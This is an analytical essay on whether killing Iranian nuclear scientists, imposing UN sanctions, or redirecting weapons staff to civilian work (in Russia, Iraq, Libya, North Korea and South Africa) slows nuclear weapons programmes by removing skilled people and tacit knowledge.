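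The usual figure of at least 14 scientists killed comes from Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, in an Associated Press interview published by Arab News as *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). The Institute lists 19 people, of whom the Israeli military had named 11. The other eight names come from Iranian media, and the Institute found no public link between any of them and the weapons programme. They include an antenna specialist, the wife of one of the 11, and an AI researcher who may have died only because a building across the street exploded. "Almost 20 scientists" therefore matches the number of reported deaths but is not a reliable count of weapons specialists.

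Less is known about the scientists killed in 2026. Strikes that year killed Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Fox News in April that many key scientists in suspected weapons work had died in 2025 and 2026. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We’ll Go No More Enriching* puts the toll of both campaigns in the dozens but does not list names. Iranian memorials are no more precise. Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026) honours scientists and academics killed in both wars, citing their work in education and artificial intelligence as well as nuclear technology.

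### The wrong workforce for a test of enrichment

The 11 men on the Israeli list are the best documented group. All had worked at or with SPND, and the Institute could identify nine as veterans of the Amad Plan. The table below shows the Institute's count by field, with some men in more than one row.

| Field | Men out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Explosives, including ways to set them off at many points at once | 6 |
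| Neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction at the right moment | 4 |
| Instruments for testing weapon components | 4 |
| Nuclear computer codes and simulation | at least 3 |
| Ballistic missiles | 3 |
| Theory of gas centrifuges | 2 |
| Buying equipment abroad | 2 |
| Nuclear propulsion for submarines | 2 |

As far as the Institute could tell, nobody on the list made rotors or ran cascades. The two men with centrifuge experience, Abdolhamid Minouchehr and Ahmadreza Zolfaghari, had published a theoretical study of how well the machines separate isotopes. Lamson, however, says some of the dead were experts in producing highly enriched uranium. Abbasi-Davani had led Iran's atomic energy organisation from 2011 to 2013, and the US Treasury credited him with advancing enrichment, but a former head of the agency is not the person who works out why a rotor shakes.

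The killings did not test premise 4 for enrichment, which limits what either side can claim from them. Iran began enriching to 60% less than five months after Fakhrizadeh's death, but he ran weapons research and the centrifuge crews did not depend on him, so the timing does not show that killing him achieved nothing. Ahmadi Roshan did work at an enrichment plant, but he was one manager, and he died seven years before the expansion began. A test would have required the loss of many machinists and operators, whose names are much harder to find than those of professors.

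Israel had a reason to target weapons designers. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* points out that enrichment was already hard to reverse, while weaponization was unfinished. Killing a specialist does more harm to work his colleagues have not yet finished and written up than to work thousands of people repeat every day.

The deaths could have slowed weaponization by depriving Iran of rare skills, by removing the managers who knew how the parts fitted together, or by making survivors and possible recruits too frightened to do the work.

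### Rare skills

If Iran had lost a rare skill, the work that needed it should have stalled. A team might have repeated tests it had already passed, dropped a difficult design for a simpler one, or looked abroad for expertise it used to have at home. Almost all the public evidence is about who died, and little of it shows whether any work stalled.

Some of the dead do look hard to replace. Saeed Borji, an explosives engineer, learned about detonators and test chambers around 2000 from Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons expert who lived in Iran for six years. Tacit knowledge passes through this kind of personal instruction. *The 9 Iranian Nuclear Scientists Israel Has Eliminated* (2025), by the advocacy group FDD, cites unnamed Western officials. FDD's profiles, which the Institute quotes, describe Minouchehr, Zolfaghari and a third victim, Amir Hossein Feghhi, as among Iran's few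 experts on how to calculate a bomb's yield, the energy it releases.

An Israeli commander told Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) that planners had started with roughly 100 scientists and picked out the most valuable. Eleven deaths out of 100 may sound like a modest loss. But suppose a speciality had only three experts. If Israel had chosen its 11 targets at random, the chance of killing all three would have been

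(11/100) × (10/99) × (9/98) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Deliberate selection can do it in one night. The share of scientists killed therefore says little about the damage, which depends on how many experts in each field survived. FDD calls the yield specialists "few", so there may be others.

Mark Fitzpatrick, a former US diplomat who specialised in non-proliferation, expects Iran to recover. He told the Associated Press that blueprints would survive, that the next generation of PhD students would work things out, and that less qualified substitutes would "get the job done eventually". His argument is strongest for a simple weapon. American designers needed five to ten years of training, but they were designing compact warheads with little margin for error. Even the Irregular Warfare Initiative, which defends the killings as effective, concedes that they would do least to stop a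 gun-type bomb. This design fires one piece of uranium into another, and it needs more uranium but far less skill. How much the lost expertise matters therefore depends partly on how crude a weapon Iran would accept.

Al Majalla reports that scientists connected to SPND made at least two secret visits to Russian institutes in 2024, seeking laser technology to simulate an implosion. Because the visits came before the killings of June 2025, they suggest that the programme had gaps while its senior experts were still alive, and they are not good evidence that the killings removed a skill.

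### Managers who knew how the parts fitted together

A weapons project can have good explosives and neutron teams and still fail because nobody can make their work fit together. If a project lost its coordinator, the signs would be parts that pass their own tests but fail when combined, or committees that stop making decisions. Outsiders would need internal documents to see either sign.

The Institute argues that the 2025 killings did this kind of damage. Six of the 11 had been senior managers at SPND. It reasons that, because the programme was so secretive, full knowledge of the latest work and of how the parts were meant to combine probably "existed only in the heads of a few". This is a plausible inference from how secret organisations work. The Irregular Warfare Initiative repeats it as a "central finding", but gives inconsistent estimates of how many people had the integrated knowledge: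 possibly fewer than forty in one passage and perhaps a dozen in another.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative also writes that, as far as is known, none of this knowledge survived in written form. Iran had tried to prevent that. When Amad's leaders met in August and September 2003 to plan its reduction, Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi called for "documenting all of the (past) performed operations". Alimohammadi wanted to keep good staff by giving them scientific work. Both were later killed, but by then the programme had a large archive. Israeli agents stole 110,000 documents from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and in 2025 Israel destroyed what the Institute calls "a copy" of the archive, so others may exist. The archive would help a new manager with the design work done before 2003, but much less with what SPND did later, when fear of leaks gave its staff a reason to write less down.

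Fakhrizadeh's death offers a partial test, because he had overseen the whole effort for about two decades. Lova Rinel, an analyst at the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris, describes the result as a delay to a programme that still exists. Israel's case for the 2025 war supports her view, because Israel said Iran's weapons work had "accelerated significantly" in the preceding months. If so, the programme took less than five years to recover from losing its most important manager. However, US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was not building a bomb, and the IAEA's Rafael Grossi said inspections had produced no credible information that it was. If they were right, Iran had no active weapons project from which to judge the effect of his death.

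Iran's recovery after 2020 may not show how well it can recover from the losses of 2025. Jordan and Whitlark describe the men killed in June 2025 as potential successors to Fakhrizadeh. Losing a manager does less harm if his deputies survive, and this time Israel killed many potential successors together. Iran did fill the top post at SPND, which Jabal Amelian held until his own death, but an appointment does not show that the new head understood the work as well as the old one.

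### Fear among successors and recruits

Fear could slow the programme even if the dead could be replaced. The signs would include resignations, refusals, emigration and fewer students in the relevant subjects. Israel clearly wanted this effect. During the 2025 war it threatened a much larger group of scientists on social media and offered rewards to informants. Zarka said that people asked to join a future weapons programme would "think twice about it", and Lamson also thinks fear could make successors less willing to take part.

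There is good evidence that Iranian scientists were afraid. After Alimohammadi's death, the cosmologist Reza Mansouri described "an atmosphere of fear" in Tehran's universities. There is much less evidence that fear made people leave nuclear work. The best-known survivor, Abbasi-Davani, became head of the atomic energy organisation within months of the attempt on his life, and shortly before his death he said on television that he would work on a nuclear weapon if asked. He was an unusually committed man, a veteran of the Revolutionary Guards, so his case is weak evidence of how a graduate student would choose a career. But Frontline's reporters also heard that Iran had been pushing people to train in theoretical physics and nuclear work for a decade or longer, while everyone knew about the assassinations.

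Scientists may also have little freedom to refuse the work. In an article summarised in *Hecker & Milani*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, Siegfried Hecker and Abbas Milani describe how Iran's government has intimidated and imprisoned its own nuclear scientists over four decades. A frightened specialist might stay in his job because leaving looked just as dangerous.

The clearest documented effect of the threat is on teaching. In August 2025 Iran International, citing The Telegraph, reported that Iran had moved most of its surviving nuclear scientists to safe houses in Tehran and the north, and that people with no connection to the programme had taken over their university posts. This may keep the scientists alive, but it separates them from the students who would learn by working beside them. Ten of the 11 men on the Israeli list had also held university positions, five of them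 at Shahid Beheshti. If the surviving experts stay in hiding for years, the damage to the next generation's training could exceed the loss of the dead men's work.

Researchers at the University of Virginia have tried to separate fear from lost knowledge. Their project, which led to the UVA National Security Data and Policy Institute's *Disrupting Nuclear Science* (2026), uses the two attacks of 29 November 2010 as a natural experiment. Shahriari and Abbasi-Davani worked at the same university, and attackers struck both on the same day. One field lost its expert, while the other lost nobody but had the same reason to be afraid. *Generate Plots*, a working draft from the project, proposes to compare the number of papers in each man's research topics before and after the attacks with the trend in the university's other topics:

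effect = (change in the target's topics) − (change in other topics)

A larger fall in Shahriari's topics than in Abbasi-Davani's would point to lost knowledge, and a similar fall in both would point to fear. But the two cases are less different than they look. Abbasi-Davani survived, but he soon left the university to run the atomic energy organisation, so his field lost much of his time too. The men also shared 25 topics, more than half of Shahriari's 43. An algorithm assigns the topics, and some results are odd, such as the inclusion of nail diseases and archaeology in Abbasi-Davani's list.

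Published papers are also a poor guide to secret work. In 2010 Physics World looked through Alimohammadi's publications and concluded that he was a mathematical physicist, not an applied nuclear one. Years later the stolen archive showed him at Amad's planning meetings, explaining why its neutron research had to stay hidden. A study of open papers can therefore measure an assassination's effect on a university department, but the effect on a weapons team could be much larger or smaller.

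### Nearly 100 cases since 1944

To look for a pattern beyond Iran, Jordan and Whitlark collected nearly 100 instances of "scientist targeting" from 1944 to 2025. In each, a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist while trying to stop an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries did this, against nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union carried out others. Since 1950 the most frequent targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iran and Iraq.

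Their research indicates that targeting scientists "may not be effective for counterproliferation". They write that removing experts may delay a programme but is unlikely to destroy it, and could make a government want nuclear weapons more. They also note that thousands more scientists may be working in Iran.

The total is hard to interpret because the cases differ so much. In the 1940s Allied and Soviet forces captured German scientists partly to use them in their own programmes, so the scientists' skills survived abroad. In 1980 Mossad allegedly bombed the home of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer whose firm was involved in Iraq's nuclear project, as a warning to other Europeans, an attack that could work only through fear. Pooling such cases with assassinations may show how often states target scientists and engineers, but it cannot show which of the three mechanisms works.

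The nearly 100 cases come from only nine programmes, and attacks on the same programme share one outcome, so they can't be treated as separate tests. States also presumably target programmes that already worry them, which are likely to be the advanced or determined ones. Those programmes may survive because they are strong, not because the method is weak. Correcting for this would require a comparison with similar programmes that nobody attacked, and there are few of those.

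### Why the delay has no reliable number

Estimates of the delay caused by the 2025 killings range from none to several years. Zarka said they had thrown the programme back "by quite a number of years". The Israeli commander who spoke to Frontline called them a major setback because he saw knowledge as the core asset of any weapons project. The Institute expects recovery to be far harder than after the earlier, isolated attacks, because Israel killed more people, threatened others and destroyed records at the same time.

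Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told Frontline that the killings had "zero" effect because the dead were university lecturers who did not work for him. That seems inconsistent with the Institute's profile of Feghhi, which describes him as a deputy head of the same organisation. Another Iranian official said that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. European governments, which wanted a negotiated settlement, made a more modest claim. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, told parliament that strikes could not destroy knowledge Iran had built up over decades. This is true, but it leaves open how long Iran would need before it could use that knowledge again.

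Most of these speakers had a motive to exaggerate or play down the damage. The president of Shahid Beheshti University had reason to play it down, yet he said that the deaths had left a gap and that "restoring it will take time", though Iran could still replace the men. His admission is therefore stronger evidence than Eslami's denial or Zarka's claim that the programme was set back by years. Lamson also expects Iran to appoint replacements but thinks the dead scientists' experience will be hard to recover. He says the full effect on weaponization is unclear.

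The effect of the killings is unclear partly because they never happened alone. Around the time of the first assassinations, the Stuxnet computer virus destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Negotiations then restricted the programme in 2015. Fakhrizadeh died nearly five months after the explosion at the Natanz assembly centre. In June 2025 the scientists died in the same days as the bombing, and Lamson counts at least 11 sites linked to weaponization hit by strikes since 2024. An explosives test could be late because a specialist is dead, a test chamber is wrecked or a manager has stopped using his telephone. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, reports early assessments that the strikes may have set the programme back by only months, but that estimate covers the whole campaign, not just the deaths.

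A delay to weaponization may also not delay the bomb if producing the material, which runs in parallel, takes longer. Suppose the material now takes 18 months and weaponization 12, and that the killings add six months to weaponization. Both then take 18 months, so the total is unchanged. Now suppose that Iran digs out its 60% uranium and enriches it further in a hidden cascade within three months. Weaponization then determines the total, and the same killings delay the bomb by the full six months. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the delay from losing the scientists depends on the condition of the hardware. Pavel Podvig, a Geneva-based analyst of nuclear forces, argued in 2025 that the material is the key element and the rest is "reasonably well-known".

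Zarka argued that Iran would have had a bomb long ago without the repeated setbacks, and that it still has none. But Iran would also have no bomb if its leaders had never ordered one. In that case, the killings may have lengthened a future project without slowing an existing one.

On this evidence, the 2025 killings most likely increased the time Iran would need to build a sophisticated weapon, perhaps by years, and added less to the time needed for a crude one. This gives premise 4 some support for weaponization, where there were few experts and Israel killed several in each field. It doesn't support the premise for enrichment, which has a much larger workforce that Israel largely left alone.

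### Resolve, secrecy and the law

Opponents of the killings argue that they make a government more determined to build a weapon. Iran treats the victims as heroes. In November 2026, sixteen years after Shahriari's death, Press TV's *How Martyr Majid Shahriari’s scientific feats advanced Iran’s nuclear and technological capabilities* (2026) was still presenting him as a symbol of scientific independence. Such tributes show how officials want the public to respond, but they don't show what the leadership decides in private. Parliament's reaction to Fakhrizadeh's death is better evidence. Within days it passed the law that led to 20% enrichment. Iran had already been breaching the nuclear deal for more than a year, so the killing of a weapons scientist did not start the expansion of enrichment, but it probably sped it up.

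Defenders of the killings reply that a government may want a weapon more and still be less able to build one. They also argue that Iran already had strong motives, so one more death makes little difference. Neither side can measure Iran's resolve. Some of the sources who spoke to Frontline's reporters in 2026 feared that Iran might now rush to build a bomb as a deterrent.

A second objection is that killings drive the work out of sight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (2012) warned that they would make a covert programme harder for inspectors to monitor and that their advantages were "modest at best". The move to safe houses fits that warning, but the killings deepened a habit of secrecy that already existed. Amad's leaders had divided their work into open and secret parts in 2003, years before the first assassination, and in 2011 Iran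 barred the IAEA from questioning Asghar Hashemitabar, a detonation specialist whom Israel later killed.

Secrecy hurts Iran too. Scientists who cannot meet freely, publish or teach will learn more slowly, and each new recruit could be an informant. Specialists in hiding are also harder for other governments to trace. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warns that some might sell their expertise to other states or to armed groups, especially if the Iranian government collapsed.

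The legal objection to the killings applies whether or not they work. International humanitarian law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and scientists are ordinarily civilians. *Assassination*, a peer-reviewed article on the targeting of nuclear scientists, starts from that position and adds that laws against murder protect them too. Those laws matter most for the attacks of 2010 to 2012, when there was no open war. But the article notes that some modern just war theories partly extend combatant status to civilians who are responsible for an unjust threat, and weapons makers are the obvious candidates.

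Israel relies on a version of this argument. Zarka said the scientists died because they were personally involved in making a nuclear weapon, not because they knew physics. Some may have lost civilian protection on narrower grounds, if they belonged to the armed forces or took a direct part in hostilities. Sedighi Saber was reportedly a senior officer in the Revolutionary Guards. The political scientist Steven David considers the scientists legitimate targets and argues that Germany and Japan would not have hesitated to kill Manhattan Project scientists. He is probably right about Germany and Japan, but that does not make such killings lawful. Podvig asks where this reasoning stops, and whether physics students would be next. The Irregular Warfare Initiative accepts that hostile states will one day cite the precedent against American and Israeli scientists. Laurie Blank, a specialist in humanitarian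 law at Emory University, said in June 2025 that outsiders knew too little about the scientists' roles and Israel's intelligence to reach a definite conclusion.

An attack on a scientist can be unlawful even if he is a lawful target, because the law requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage of the strike. The Washington Post and the investigative group Bellingcat verified at least 71 civilian deaths in the strikes on scientists, including a two-month-old baby, according to The Jerusalem Post. In one Tehran apartment block, the strike on Tehranchi also killed the daughter, son-in-law and grandson of Iraj Rasooli, a microbiologist who lived three floors below him. The Israeli commander told Frontline that his forces had done everything possible to limit such deaths. The military advantage was a delay to a weapon, and Israel had to estimate in advance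 how long that delay would be, which analysts still disagree about.

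## Shrinking the skilled workforce through sanctions or new jobs

Outside governments can also try to weaken a nuclear workforce without killing anyone. They can use sanctions to cut specialists off from foreign teachers, colleagues and supplies, or pay weapons scientists and technicians to make a voluntary move to civilian work. Neither method removes what people already know, but both change what they practise, whom they work with and whom they can train, and tacit knowledge depends on all three.

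### What the UN resolutions restrict

The UN Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010. The JCPOA ended them in January 2016 but let its members bring them back if Iran broke the deal. Britain, France and Germany started this "snapback" procedure in August 2025, and the resolutions returned a month later. They have no end date, so lifting them would take a new Council vote. Russia and China call the snapback invalid, which leaves a large gap in enforcement. North Korea has been under UN sanctions continuously since 2006, and the Council tightened them sharply in 2016 and 2017.

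The table shows the UN measures in force in 2026 that affect the nuclear workforce.

| Tool | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Listing people and institutes, whose assets states must freeze | About 40 people and nearly 80 organisations | About 80 people and 75 organisations |
| Travel bans | Listed people | Listed people |
| Specialised teaching | The Council "calls upon" states to prevent it | Binding ban that names nuclear engineering, advanced physics, materials science and other fields |
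| Scientific cooperation | IAEA technical help limited mainly to food, farming, medicine and safety | Suspended except for medical exchanges, and nuclear projects need approval from a UN committee |
| Materials and equipment | Ban on goods for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water | Ban on nuclear goods, and on most metals and industrial machinery |

Putting someone on a sanctions list has little effect on his work if he lives in his own country and the state pays his salary. The UN Security Council listed the Iranian scientists Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani in March 2007, and both continued their nuclear careers. A UN committee listed Ri Hong Sop, Yongbyon's former director, in July 2009, and in 2017 North Korean state media showed him as head of the institute that designs the country's warheads. A listing is more useful as a warning to foreign banks, suppliers and universities.

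Limits on teaching are harder to apply than travel bans because officials have to decide which courses are dangerous. The Netherlands had reason to be strict because A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from a Dutch firm in the 1970s. In 2008 it barred Iranians from certain nuclear courses and sites unless they had an exemption. Dutch courts struck down the rule as discrimination by nationality because the government had not shown why it needed to treat all Iranians as a risk.

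### Whether sanctions slowed training or supply

The North Korean case offers little evidence that a ban on foreign teaching can stop a nuclear programme. Hecker (2021), in *Cooperative Threat Reduction*, writes that the country's nuclear scientists trained almost exclusively at home and had few chances to meet foreign colleagues. Some had worked at the Soviet-led research institute in Dubna, but only into the 1960s. The programme therefore depended very little on foreign universities by 2009, when the Council first asked states to restrict teaching, and it had already tested a bomb by then.

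Isolation probably affected the quality of the workforce. At Yongbyon, Hecker met competent engineers but few scientists, and none he would call world-leading. He adds that the programme did not need them, because it could apply well-known science with good engineering.

Iran sends more students abroad, so it has more to lose from such limits. But it can train its own specialists, since many of its weapons scientists have taught at Iranian universities. A teaching ban would mainly affect the next generation, and its effect would be hard to separate from the effects of the killings or ordinary emigration.

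The clearest case of lost skill at Yongbyon came from a lack of material. The site's research reactor lost its Soviet fuel supply long before the UN imposed sanctions. The researchers stayed, but they had much less to practise on. According to Hecker, the site's capacity for nuclear research and making medical isotopes declined significantly as a result. Ri told Hecker that he regretted the loss.

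Sanctions have slowed supply too. In 2012 the UN panel of experts on Iran reported that sanctions were delaying purchases of some critical items, although enrichment continued. The UN measures were not in force after 2021, when Iran's centrifuge fleet grew much faster, so that growth doesn't show they had been useless. But Iran faced heavy US sanctions in those years and still obtained enough carbon fibre to make thousands of rotors. The UN measures returned three months after the bombing of June 2025, so it will be difficult to separate their effect from that of the workshops' destruction.

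Critics reply that denying parts to a state pushes it to make them itself, an argument also made about export controls on chips. In 2013 Scott Kemp and Joshua Pollack examined North Korean technical publications and state media, and concluded that the country had learned to make several key centrifuge components itself. Hecker had doubted this three years earlier. If Kemp and Pollack are right, the sanctions made the skilled workforce larger, because each part that North Korea could no longer buy needed a team who could make it. Those people would remain after an agreement had removed the centrifuges.

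The reply does not hold for every item. The import shortage that encouraged North Korea to make small centrifuge parts also helped keep it from finishing its 50-megawatt reactor. An engineer can try dozens of versions of a bearing in a workshop, but large reactor components need heavy industry. Denying imports also works better against a state with few engineers of its own. Libya relied on Khan's network for centrifuge parts, and it gave up its programme soon after the United States and its allies intercepted a shipment in October 2003.

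Sanctions can therefore make a programme slower and more expensive, but there is little evidence that they have shrunk an experienced workforce. Outsiders now know less about their effects because in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea.

### The science centres in Moscow and Kyiv

Redirection began as a response to the Soviet collapse. Hecker reports that about a million people worked in the Soviet nuclear industry, 100,000 of them in the weapons complexes. Between 10,000 and 15,000 had highly classified information, and two or three thousand knew advanced weapon technologies. Their pay was falling sharply, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to states that wanted a bomb.

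The International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow in 1994, and a sister centre in Kyiv followed. A team at a weapons institute would propose a civilian research project. The team's government had to approve it, and the funding governments, chiefly the United States, the European Union and Japan, then chose which proposals to support. The centres paid the scientists directly so that institute directors could not take a share, and the payments were tax-free. Projects typically lasted two or three years, and most scientists worked on them part-time while keeping their jobs at the institutes.

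Each centre had its own governing board, secretariat and staff (Harrington and DeThomas, 2010, *Organizational Options for Redirecting DPRK Nuclear Experts*). The founding agreements also had to settle matters such as site access, financial audits and liability for accidents. Redirection programmes usually take one to two years to get going.

The US Department of Energy ran two further programmes. The Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention paired former weapons scientists with American companies, and the Nuclear Cities Initiative tried to bring new businesses to the closed towns where Russia built its bombs.

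From 1991 to 2008 the United States spent over $1.2 billion to discourage the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons expertise from the former Soviet states. That would be $12,000 each, or about $700 a year, if divided among all 100,000 people in the nuclear weapons complexes, or $80,000 to $120,000 each if divided among only the 10,000 to 15,000 with highly classified information. The true figures are lower, because some of the money went to biological and chemical weapons experts. The budget could help the specialists with the most sensitive knowledge through bad years, but it was far too small to find new careers for everyone.

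This helps explain why evaluations disagree. According to Hecker, the political scientist Sharon Weiner found that the US government widely regarded the programmes as failures because they had created few civilian jobs. She considers them much more successful at preventing the transfer of critical weapons knowledge. Hecker agrees, but he is not a neutral judge because he helped build the cooperation between the American and Russian laboratories.

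*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber, provides more direct evidence from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About one in five said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. The grants may not explain the whole difference, because scientists who win foreign grants probably have better prospects to begin with. Scientists who say they would consider such a job also may never take one.

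The US Government Accountability Office was more critical. In 2007 it examined 97 projects of the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which had paid about 6,450 people, and found that more than half of those people did not claim any weapons experience. Harrington and DeThomas defend teams that mix weapons scientists with others, on the principle that weapons scientists need to rejoin the open scientific community and cannot do so by working only with each other. But officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes also told the auditors that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, which meant that a programme intended to draw people away from weapons institutes was helping to sustain those institutes.

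Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015, and the centre's headquarters moved to Kazakhstan. By then the Russian government could pay its weapons scientists again, and most of the institutes were still working on nuclear weapons. The grants had helped keep expertise in the country but had not made it harder for Russia to use.

### Smaller programmes in Iraq and Libya

In Iraq, by contrast, the occupation authorities had dissolved the weapons scientists' organisations in 2003. The US State Department planned a two-year programme and set up a centre in Baghdad that paid monthly stipends to former weapons specialists, probably no more than a couple of hundred, while they looked for civilian projects. Harrington and DeThomas describe a scientific advisory group that took part in the programme's decisions from the beginning, and recommend something similar for North Korea. The violence in Baghdad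 made normal research almost impossible, and contact with Americans could put a scientist in danger.

Libya kept its institutions when it gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003, so it needed no separate centre. The State Department coordinated technical help to the existing institutions. Much of this help went to water desalination and nuclear medicine, including at the Tajoura nuclear research centre, which Libya renamed as a centre for renewable energy and desalination.

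There is little public evidence about what became of the participants in either country. Neither programme is a good test of whether redirection delays a restart, because Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and Libya had never got a full centrifuge plant to work. Harrington and DeThomas warn that success in redirection is hard to measure and that programmes have often suffered from promising too much.

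### New jobs for Yongbyon's staff

The disablement of Yongbyon in 2007 and 2008 raised the question of what its staff would do next. North Korea's nuclear workforce numbered only a few thousand, and Hecker thinks perhaps a few hundred of them knew highly classified details of weapon design and engineering. He also thought the North Koreans would be easier to redirect than the Russians because most were engineers, who may be content with any project that lets them build something, while physicists may want to go on doing physics.

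*Non-Nuclear Options for Engagement of Personnel Associated with the DPRK Nuclear Program* (Hood and Harrington, September 2008) proposed new jobs to suit the trades of North Korea's nuclear staff. Reactor control specialists could work on power stations and the electricity grid, which the country needed badly. Machinists could make pumps, filters and vehicle parts. Chemists could test medicines or find safe ways to process electronic waste. Nuclear specialists might resist a complete change, so the paper suggested work that still drew on their core knowledge, such as medical imaging or tracing groundwater with isotopes. Some staff could spend three to five years at Kaesong, an industrial park where South Korean firms employed North Korean workers, and then take their experience elsewhere.

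Ri had other priorities. He told Hecker that he wanted Yongbyon to help provide nuclear electricity. He also wanted the research reactor to make isotopes again, because the country needed them to treat thyroid cancer. Hecker brought him a detailed plan in 2008, based on work at a similar reactor in Tashkent. North Korean diplomats worried more about the ordinary factory workers than about the engineers, and asked whether the United States could help expand the silk industry in the nearby town.

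The largest proposal was to finish the two light-water reactors that North Korea had been promised under the Agreed Framework, which were about 35% complete when work stopped. Mulligan and Choi, who had managed the project and knew its staffing plans, wrote in *Redirection of DPRK Nuclear Talent to the LWR Project* that the plant would need about 520 permanent staff, including 160 licensed operators, and that North Korea would need another 100 to 150 people to regulate it. If Yongbyon and the other nuclear sites employed 3,000 people, there would be enough jobs for about a fifth of them.

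However, fewer of the jobs would have gone to people from Yongbyon. The project had already chosen 520 trainees from about 750 candidates, who came from research institutes, universities and other technical organisations. In October 2002, 125 of the trainees completed a 13-week classroom course. They were due to train next at a working South Korean plant, but the political crisis that ended the Agreed Framework prevented this. Mulligan and Choi wanted to give priority to the existing trainees and add others from Yongbyon. They also expected inspections and repairs to take at least a year before construction could resume.

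The proposals would have affected a later restart in different ways. Machinists who went to Kaesong would have joined separate firms and lost touch with their old teams. A light-water plant would have kept hundreds of nuclear workers together and given them steady practice in reactor operation, radiation protection and nuclear-grade welding, though not in making metal fuel or separating plutonium. Harrington and DeThomas expected North Korea to want "to preserve dearly won technological capabilities" and to want profitable work for its technical elite. Ri's wishes fit that description well. The options North Korea found most attractive were therefore the ones that would have preserved most of its nuclear skills.

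None of this went ahead. The disablement agreement did not include redirection, and North Korean officials had told Hecker that new jobs could wait until the facilities were gone, which never happened. Hecker blames the Bush administration for changing its demands on declarations and verification. He also points to Kim Jong Il's stroke in August 2008, after which North Korea felt vulnerable and turned back to its nuclear deterrent. Hood and Harrington finished their paper a month after the stroke. By the summer of 2009, North Korea had tested a second bomb and put its staff back to work on plutonium and enrichment.

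Sanctions have since made most of these ideas illegal without special permission. South Korea closed its operations at Kaesong in 2016. UN Security Council resolutions from that year prohibit the teaching and scientific cooperation that redirection requires, and a UN committee would have to approve each nuclear project. Isotope production at Yongbyon would probably need the committee's approval too, despite the exception for medical exchanges. A government that wanted to offer North Korea's engineers civilian work would first have to persuade the Council to relax the sanctions meant to isolate them.

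### Keeping a team together or breaking it up

Redirection is meant both to stop specialists from selling their expertise abroad and to hinder a restart, but these aims conflict. The easiest way to stop the sale of expertise is to keep specialists in steady jobs at a known site, among colleagues who would notice if they left, but this also keeps the team ready for a restart. Scattering the staff makes a restart harder, but some of them may end up poor, resentful and out of sight.

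A simple calculation shows why the two risks behave differently. A sale takes only one person. If each of *n* former staff has a small and independent chance *p* of selling secrets, then

chance of at least one sale = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 230 people and a one-in-a-thousand chance each, the result is about 21%. Halving *p* for everyone would cut it to about 11%.

A restart needs people from every speciality on the team. Suppose there are ten specialities with three experienced people in each, and at least one person from each must return. If each person has a 90% chance of returning, the chance of filling all ten specialities is about 99%. If dispersal cuts each person's chance to 50%, the chance of filling any one speciality is still 87.5%, but the chance of filling all ten falls to 26% (0.875¹⁰). These numbers are invented, and the calculation might not hold if a government can order people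 back to work. Missing specialists would also usually delay a restart rather than prevent it.

The conflict is therefore weaker than it first appears. The risk of a sale depends mainly on how well individuals are doing, while the ability to restart depends on teams staying together. A programme that broke up the teams but found each member a good job could reduce both risks. It would have to pay for individual careers instead of supporting institutes, nearly the opposite of what happened in Russia.

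Ritchie's account of irreversible disarmament helps show how far a skilled workforce has to be dispersed. It covers materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. Borrowing from research on how technologies disappear, he distinguishes weak from strong decline. In weak decline, people have stopped using a technology but its elements survive, so reconnecting them can be straightforward, as it was for Yongbyon's small reactor after the freeze. In strong decline, the elements have decayed or vanished, and a restart means inventing much of the system again. On this view, no disarmament is completely irreversible, because a determined state can probably rebuild a bomb if it accepts the time and cost.

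Ritchie's best evidence that weak decline can turn into strong decline comes from the United States, which tried to prevent this. The country stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, but from 1993 the government required its laboratories to stay ready to resume them within two to three years. The laboratories ran exercises, assigned technical staff to the task and kept a list of retired experts. A 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory nevertheless concluded that the country would struggle to resume testing in that time, because the test teams had dispersed and much of the equipment had fallen out of use. John Hopkins, a former Los Alamos official, wrote that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

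If a rich country with a large weapons budget could not keep a team fully ready, a state that had disarmed would probably find it even harder. Preserving a workforce is therefore less dangerous than it sounds, provided the pause is long and the staff do not practise the relevant work. But the deadline was for a fully instrumented test of a modern warhead. In 2017 the US Department of Energy thought it could carry out a simple test in six to ten months. The laboratories had also kept designing and maintaining warheads, so only one part of the system had declined.

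### South Africa

South Africa, the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up, is a warning that skilled staff redirected as a group can move from civilian to military work and back within about a decade. The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) traces the weapons work to the Reactor Development division of the country's Atomic Energy Board, which had been designing a new type of power reactor. The government cancelled that project in 1969 but kept the division, and in 1971 assigned it to develop nuclear explosives, officially for mining and construction. The division's scientists did most of the physics for the later weapons. When the state arms company, Armscor, took over in 1980, a small group of key staff moved to its new plant and the rest went back to civilian reactor work.

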